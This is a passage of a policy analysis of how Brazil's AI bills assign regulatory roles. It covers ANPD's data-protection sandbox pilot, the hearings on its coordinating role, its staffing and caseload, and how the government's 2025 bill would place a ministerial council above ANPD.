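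The call excludes tests in the market or open to the public, whereas the bill's sandboxes would matter most for trials with real patients, customers or job applicants. This makes the pilot safer than such trials, but it gives ANPD less practice with the decisions that would matter most under the bill, such as when to stop a test that has begun to harm people. The call does include a procedure for ending a test early, but ANPD must normally hear the participant first.

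### Setting rules aside

ANPD does not use this power in the pilot. Participants must follow the whole LGPD. After the consultation, ANPD decided not to suspend or relax any provision because it wanted to see how the existing law applies to AI.

This fits oddly with AGU's own account of sandboxes. In an earlier opinion from 2023, ANPD's lawyers described relief from burdensome rules as the main advantage of a sandbox. The pilot is closer to the advisory programmes that AGU's handbook treats as a simpler alternative, with technical tests added, than to a sandbox in which a regulator suspends a rule and observes the results.

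Participants do get protection from punishment. Under a draft of the call, ANPD would not fine those who followed its rules and guidance in good faith. Advocacia-Geral da União advised against this exemption, arguing that a penalty should depend on the circumstances of each case and that a general exemption would weaken the duty to obey the LGPD. The board nevertheless approved a broader exemption. If a test reveals a breach, ANPD will use guidance and prevention instead of opening a sanction case, provided the participant follows the call's rules and acts on ANPD's guidance promptly and in good faith.

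Wimmer based this on the 2021 law and on AGU's handbook, which favours guidance over punishment in sandboxes. Her argument is reasonable, but it means that AGU's lawyers at ANPD took a different position from AGU's handbook. A participant who relied on the promise would be safer if the law itself contained it.

The pilot therefore offers participants some protection from penalties, which articles 55 to 57 of the Senate text do not. This resembles the EU's protection from fines, but it is based on a clause in a call for participants and covers only enforcement by ANPD. ANPD could try to repeat the clause in a sandbox under the AI law. If it did, the pilot's final evaluation might provide evidence on whether companies disclose more problems when they do not expect a penalty.

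Wimmer's version also reverses the draft's ban on ANPD's inspection department joining the sandbox commission, listing it among the departments that should preferably have a member. This would let inspectors learn about AI first-hand, but it could make cautious companies less open.

### Working with sectoral authorities

The three products happen to be well suited to practising coordination because they touch on health, rail transport and banking. The method includes a form where the team records which laws and regulators apply to a product, any overlap between them, and the agreements the regulators could use to resolve it. ANPD would face similar overlaps as coordinator of the SIA.

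So far the work has been limited to paperwork. In the first cycle, Prevvine and Synapse completed the forms on their technology, while the USP team was still preparing the form on other regulators. ANPD noted that Prevvine's product might fall under additional health rules and need further analysis. The meetings listed for the cycle included the companies, USP and ANPD, but no sectoral authority. The main visible influence of another regulator is the scale for technological maturity, which comes from a guide by the electricity regulator, ANEEL.

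The pilot's method allows, but does not require, discussions with sectoral authorities in the later cycles. A meeting with Anvisa about Prevvine's medical answers would be useful practice for the triage case in which two agencies have powers over the same product. But ANPD would still be leading the test, so the pilot gives it no practice in commenting on a sectoral authority's sandbox, where it would have to persuade a regulator that is free to ignore its comments.

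### AI that uses no personal data

ANPD's pilot excluded systems that use no personal data because the agency's present authority comes from the LGPD, which does not cover such systems. The draft call would have admitted projects that merely "planned to involve" personal data, but Advocacia-Geral da União recommended deleting those words so that nobody could think personal data were optional. The Senate text would remove this limit on ANPD's authority wherever ANPD is the residual regulator.

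Metatext's test comes nearest to the limits of data protection law, because it concerns bank data that are supposed to be anonymous, and the LGPD generally stops applying once data can no longer be linked to a person. But checking whether the anonymisation works is still a data protection question. Some of the pilot's methods would carry over to other systems, including the risk map, the maturity scale and the comparison of a company's claims with test results. ANPD would still have to learn how to judge systems such as software that controls machines in a furniture factory, where the main risk is injury to workers and there may be no personal data to protect.

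## The debate over giving ANPD the coordinating role

The Senate draft that named ANPD as coordinator came a month after the agency had proposed itself for the role. ANPD (2024) argued that AI cuts across sectors, so a central body has to harmonise the rules nationally. It considered itself the best candidate because it protects a right that matters throughout public and private life and has technical and regulatory expertise. Brazil could accept the need for a central body and still prefer a different coordinator.

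### What ANPD asked for

ANPD wanted much more power than the Senate eventually gave it. Under its proposed amendments to Gomes's April 2024 draft, only the competent authority could impose the AI law's penalties, and its powers over AI would prevail over those of other public bodies. Its interpretation of the law would also be final within the administration. The LGPD already gives ANPD similar precedence on personal data. ANPD would have to hear sectoral authorities when it made rules for their fields and before it imposed serious penalties, such as suspending a system.

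ANPD wanted to write a general regulation for sandboxes with common objectives, criteria and limits, to which sectoral authorities could add their own. It expected this to make the AI sandboxes compatible with each other. The Senate text instead lets ANPD and the sectoral authorities write their own application procedures.

ANPD's best argument for centralising was that people's rights should not change completely from one sector to another. Suppose one AI system refuses someone a loan and another refuses the same person health insurance. If two regulators interpret the right to an explanation differently, that person may get a detailed answer from the bank and a vague one from the insurer, which a single interpreter would prevent.

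The Senate named ANPD as coordinator but let the sectoral authorities keep their power to punish companies, and gave ANPD no power to overrule them. Some objections to a powerful central regulator therefore apply more to ANPD's May 2024 proposals than to the Senate text.

### Whether a permanent coordinator is necessary

The Chamber's special committee held twelve public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). On 16 September, Dora Kaufman, a researcher on the social effects of AI, spoke against ANPD's coordinating role. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarises her proposals. Kaufman said neither ANPD nor any other central agency could have the knowledge and capacity to regulate so many sectors. She wanted sectoral agencies to have the final decision in their own fields,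 and ministries to regulate the fields that have no agency.

Kaufman proposed that the members of the SIA elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years, to harmonise their work and share good practices. This would stop one agency from accumulating power, but a coordinator might leave office before finishing anything difficult. ANPD's sandbox took almost three years to get from its first partnership to its first cycle of tests.

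Other speakers at the hearing were closer to the Senate's design, though their positions were also compatible with a central body other than ANPD. Renan Gaya, from the management ministry, supported sectoral agencies together with central regulation. Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted stronger specialised sectoral bodies and a national reference centre to set protocols and limits.

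Kaufman's point about expertise is hard to dispute, since the Central Bank knows more about credit scoring than ANPD does, and Anvisa knows more about medical devices. But the Senate text already leaves the specific rules to those regulators. Her objection is more serious for ANPD's binding general norms, because an incident-reporting procedure that suits a chatbot might work badly for hospital equipment. ANPD's duty to write those norms with the other regulators should reduce that risk.

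Kaufman also said that earlier hearings had reached a consensus that sectoral agencies should lead. This is her reading, and it does not establish what the Central Bank, Anvisa or Anatel want. Regulators could agree that they should lead in their own fields and still disagree about whether ANPD should coordinate them.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer a familiar regulator or no regulator at all. Marcos Ferrari, the head of the telecommunications association Conexis, praised Anatel's work on simplifying regulation but asked the Chamber to exclude telecommunications from the AI law. IBM's representative, Jonathan Goudinho, focused on how the bill classifies high-risk systems and divides duties between developers and users of AI. Shortly before the Senate vote in December 2024, Brasil de Fato reported resistance to the bill from Google, Meta and CNI, the national confederation of industry.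 Their resistance was to the bill as a whole, so it is poor evidence of what they think of ANPD.

Alexandre Amorim, the head of Serpro, a state-owned company that processes data for the federal government, suggested that Serpro and Dataprev, another public company, take part in the SIA. He also proposed a "provisional SIA" to start applying the law. Serpro has built more than 250 AI solutions, so as a member it would help shape rules for its own products.

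### AI problems that do not concern personal data

Arguing for an exemption, Ferrari told the committee that AI for managing a telecommunications network does not affect fundamental rights. His example also shows a weakness in ANPD's case. Software that reroutes traffic around a damaged cable could cut off a city without misusing anyone's data. ANPD's mandate extends to every sector, but that doesn't mean ANPD understands every kind of harm AI can do there.

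Competition is another example. A company might use its control of training data to keep rivals out of a market, which data protection law is not designed to prevent. The government bill leaves such cases to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Under article 11, members of the SIA would have to tell CADE immediately about anything they found that might matter for competition law. CADE could also order developers of high-risk AI to give it access to their training, validation and test data when it needed the data to investigate concrete signs of an infringement. ANPD would need to know only enough about competition law to recognise when to notify CADE.

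ANPD's mandate has also widened since it made its case in 2024. In September 2025 the government put it in charge of enforcing ECA Digital, a new law that protects children online. The law covers age checks, parental supervision, electronic games and advertising, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). These subjects go beyond data protection, so ANPD is now harder to dismiss as a regulator with only one subject. The new law also gives it a great deal of other work.

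### Staff and unfinished work

ANPD started with 36 management posts and no staff of its own, and borrowed people from other public bodies. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, used the agency's six-year report to show that it grew from 50 people in 2021 to 412 in October 2026. Of these, 188 were on loan from other bodies and 171 were temporary. A law of February 2026 created 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists, but ANPD's own civil service career was not yet effectively staffed.

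ANPD's work has not kept up with the growth in its staff. It had opened 36 cases that could lead to penalties since November 2020, and 28 were unfinished in October 2026. Queiroz treats this as a sign of weak enforcement but accepts that the number of cases alone does not measure effectiveness. ANPD prefers to guide companies before punishing them. When it checked whether 56 organisations had a data protection officer and a contact channel for the public, 27 fully corrected their practices. Another 21 did not answer ANPD's requests and now account for more than half of all its penalty cases. ANPD also fined ByteDance Brasil, the owner of TikTok, 153.7 million reais in August 2026 over children's data.

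ANPD's slow rule-making may matter more for the coordinating role, because general norms would be its main power over other regulators. By October 2026, it had completed or closed two of the 19 projects on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. Sixteen were under way, including rules on AI and on anonymising data, and one had not started. The AI law would add norms that ANPD would have to discuss with the other regulators.

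ANPD acknowledged in its annual report that a larger budget and workforce were essential for the children's law alone. ANPD's *Relatório de Gestão da Ouvidoria*, the report of its ombudsman's office, describes a reduced staff and rising demand in 2025. Many of the new employees arrived after that, so the 2025 shortage does not prove that ANPD is still too small.

The agency is also setting up an AI centre in its innovation laboratory. Lucas Anjos, ANPD's head of technological innovation, said the centre would build up infrastructure and specialist staff (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). That would help with the main gap the sandbox pilot exposed, ANPD's dependence on the University of São Paulo for much of the technical work. But the centre was still being built in September 2026, and ANPD would need to keep its specialists after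 their temporary contracts of up to five years end.

ANPD's limited capacity is therefore a good argument for giving it money and time before the law takes effect, but a weaker one for choosing another coordinator. A new agency would start with even less capacity, and ministries would have to create the departments that Kaufman proposed.

### The amendments against residual power

In late 2024 three senators tried to stop ANPD from becoming the residual regulator. Carlos Portinho's amendment 156 and Mecias de Jesus's amendment 160 would have deleted both provisions that grant the power, item V of article 46 and article 47. The two senators argued that the provisions overlapped and concentrated too much power in ANPD. Marcos Rogério's amendment 153 would have deleted article 47, as part of a wider attempt to remove rules on internet platforms and the integrity of information.

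Gomes recorded amendments 156 and 160 as partly accepted, although he kept both provisions. He answered that the powers did not overlap and that the text clarified who would regulate activities without a regulator of their own. He accepted the part of amendment 153 that took internet applications off the high-risk list, but did not separately answer its objection to article 47.

Gomes's reply is only partly convincing. The senators had complained that two provisions granted the same power, but he answered that two regulators would not have the same power. He was right, at least where it is clear which activities have a regulator. But the duplication stayed in the text, and he did not address the complaint about concentration. Sectoral authorities also make rules and punish violations, but each does so in only one field, while ANPD would do so in every field without another regulator.

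In May 2024, ANPD had also asked the Senate to delete the clause on its "full" competence in unregulated activities, because it thought regulators would struggle to separate full from partial competence. But ANPD wanted the clause replaced with authority in all sectors, while the senators wanted to reduce its authority. Data Privacy Brasil's 2025 legal opinion questioned the same boundary between ANPD's residual and general powers.

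Without the residual power, a company that sells CV-screening software to shops might have duties under the AI law but no regulator to enforce them. Kaufman's plan would give such cases to ministries, but the President can dismiss ministers at will, while ANPD's directors have fixed terms. The residual power concentrates authority, but ANPD seems a safer place for it than a ministry.

### Why the government sent its own bill

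The President sent PL 6237/2025 to Congress on 8 December 2025, a year after the Senate vote. The reason may have been constitutional. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the President can introduce some kinds of bill, including those that create federal ministries and other public bodies. The Supreme Federal Court has applied this rule to laws that change the structure or duties of executive bodies, and it does not accept that the President's signature corrects a violation.

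Because a senator introduced PL 2338/2023, someone could challenge the chapter that creates the SIA and gives ANPD new duties, even if the rest of the law was valid. Gomes's April 2024 draft was less open to this challenge on one point, because it let the Executive choose the coordinator. Defenders of the chapter could argue that Congress may regulate AI and that ANPD already exists, but the long list of new powers makes this harder to argue.

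In their explanatory memo, the ministers do not mention any defect in the Senate's bill, but call it "necessary and opportune" for the Executive to initiate a bill on its own organisation. That wording closely matches the constitutional rule, so curing the defect was plausibly one of the aims. It was probably not the only one, since the government could have cured the defect by copying the Senate's chapter, but instead changed who would be in charge.

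A bill from the President does not by itself remove the risk. If the Chamber added the government's provisions to PL 2338/2023 and passed that bill, a court might still have to decide whose initiative the chapter was. Passing PL 6237/2025 separately would be safer on this point.

### How the government bill changes ANPD's position

Marques Junior (2025) sent the text of PL 6237/2025 to a committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers for an opinion, noting that it would alter the provisions of PL 2338/2023. The biggest change is the CBIA, a new council above the regulators. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and the head of ANPD.

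| Matter | Senate text | Government bill |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the system | ANPD coordinates | CBIA coordinates and supervises national AI policy |
| CRIA | Council for cooperation between regulators, which ANPD coordinates | Advisory committee of civil society and business |
| ANPD's binding general norms | Three listed subjects, in collaboration with other regulators | Any norms needed for the law's obligations, after consulting the other members |
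| Activities with no regulator | ANPD | ANPD |
| Another regulator's sandbox | ANPD receives notice and may comment | The same |
| Priority access to sandboxes for small firms, startups and research institutions | Duty of sectoral authorities | Duty of sectoral authorities, and of ANPD as residual regulator |

The CBIA would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, and ANPD and the sectoral authorities would implement them. The CBIA would also set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities' powers and could require any regulator to consider updating the list of high-risk uses. It would have to consult the other SIA members first but could ignore their advice. ANPD would have at most one voice among six if all five ministers joined.

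It is unclear how far the guidelines would bind regulators. Under article 2, regulators implement them, while under article 8, regulators take the general guidance and norms of ANPD and the CBIA into account. The difference could matter most for the Central Bank, because its autonomy rests on a complementary law, which an ordinary law like this one cannot override. The bill does not let the CBIA reverse a regulator's decision in an individual case.

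This arrangement conflicts with ANPD's 2024 request for a coordinator free from hierarchical control, which it made partly because the coordinator would also regulate the public sector. Gaya told the Chamber that 42 public bodies were already using 117 AI solutions. Under the government bill, ANPD would monitor the transparency of high-risk AI in federal bodies while carrying out guidelines from ministers whose departments might be using such systems.

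The government bill would, however, give ANPD more power to make rules. It turns the three subjects in the Senate text into examples, much as ANPD had proposed in May 2024. ANPD would have to consult the other members before issuing a general norm and publish its analysis of their comments, but it would not need their consent. This clarifies "collaboration", which the Senate text leaves vague. If the Central Bank objected to a draft norm on incident reports, ANPD could respond to the objection and issue the norm anyway.

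However, the wider power depends on another law. The government bill refers to obligations "in this Law" but imposes very few on companies. It does not define AI, list the high-risk uses or set any fines, and it mentions "new" high-risk uses as if a list already existed. On its own, it would create regulators with few rules to enforce. It also creates no posts for ANPD. The two bills make sense only together, and Congress would have to remove the contradictions between them.

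The government bill would give business the formal place in the system that Gomes had refused it. The bill keeps the initials CRIA but turns the council of regulators into an advisory committee that includes companies and people affected by AI. It creates no other permanent forum for the regulators, so ANPD would lose the meetings it was supposed to lead. ANPD could still sign agreements with other regulators and investigate companies jointly with them.

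Article 6 makes ANPD the residual regulator, and article 8 again grants it the power to regulate, supervise and punish in that role, so the kind of duplication that Portinho and Mecias de Jesus criticised remains. The residual power may be wider than in the Senate text. Gomes described the Senate's version as covering economic activities, while article 6 covers economic and social ones. It could therefore cover a charity that uses AI to decide whom to help.

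The new duty of priority access would apply to the CV-screening test, where ANPD acts as residual regulator, but it might not apply to a sandbox that ANPD runs only under the LGPD, like the present pilot. The government bill also lets sectoral authorities, and ANPD as residual regulator, follow the CBIA's guidelines to create simplified regimes and define when companies' obligations are reduced or waived. Regulators could use these powers for companies in a sandbox, although the bill does not link them to sandboxes. Unlike the Senate text, the government bill has no article on liability for harm caused during a test.

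The government bill assigns coordination to the CBIA and describes ANPD as the authority designated to exercise the powers in article 5. ANPD is therefore more accurately described as the general rule-maker and residual regulator, although some summaries still call it the coordinator. The government's own memo adds to the confusion by calling ANPD the "competent authority", the Senate's term for the coordinator. ANPD would still do some coordinating, such as standardising the procedure for adding high-risk uses and publishing the combined list.

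The Chamber had not settled on either design by mid-2026. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished on 9 June, and a blocked voting agenda was also delaying the vote, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Ribeiro would have to decide whether to keep ANPD at the head of the system or put the CBIA above it.
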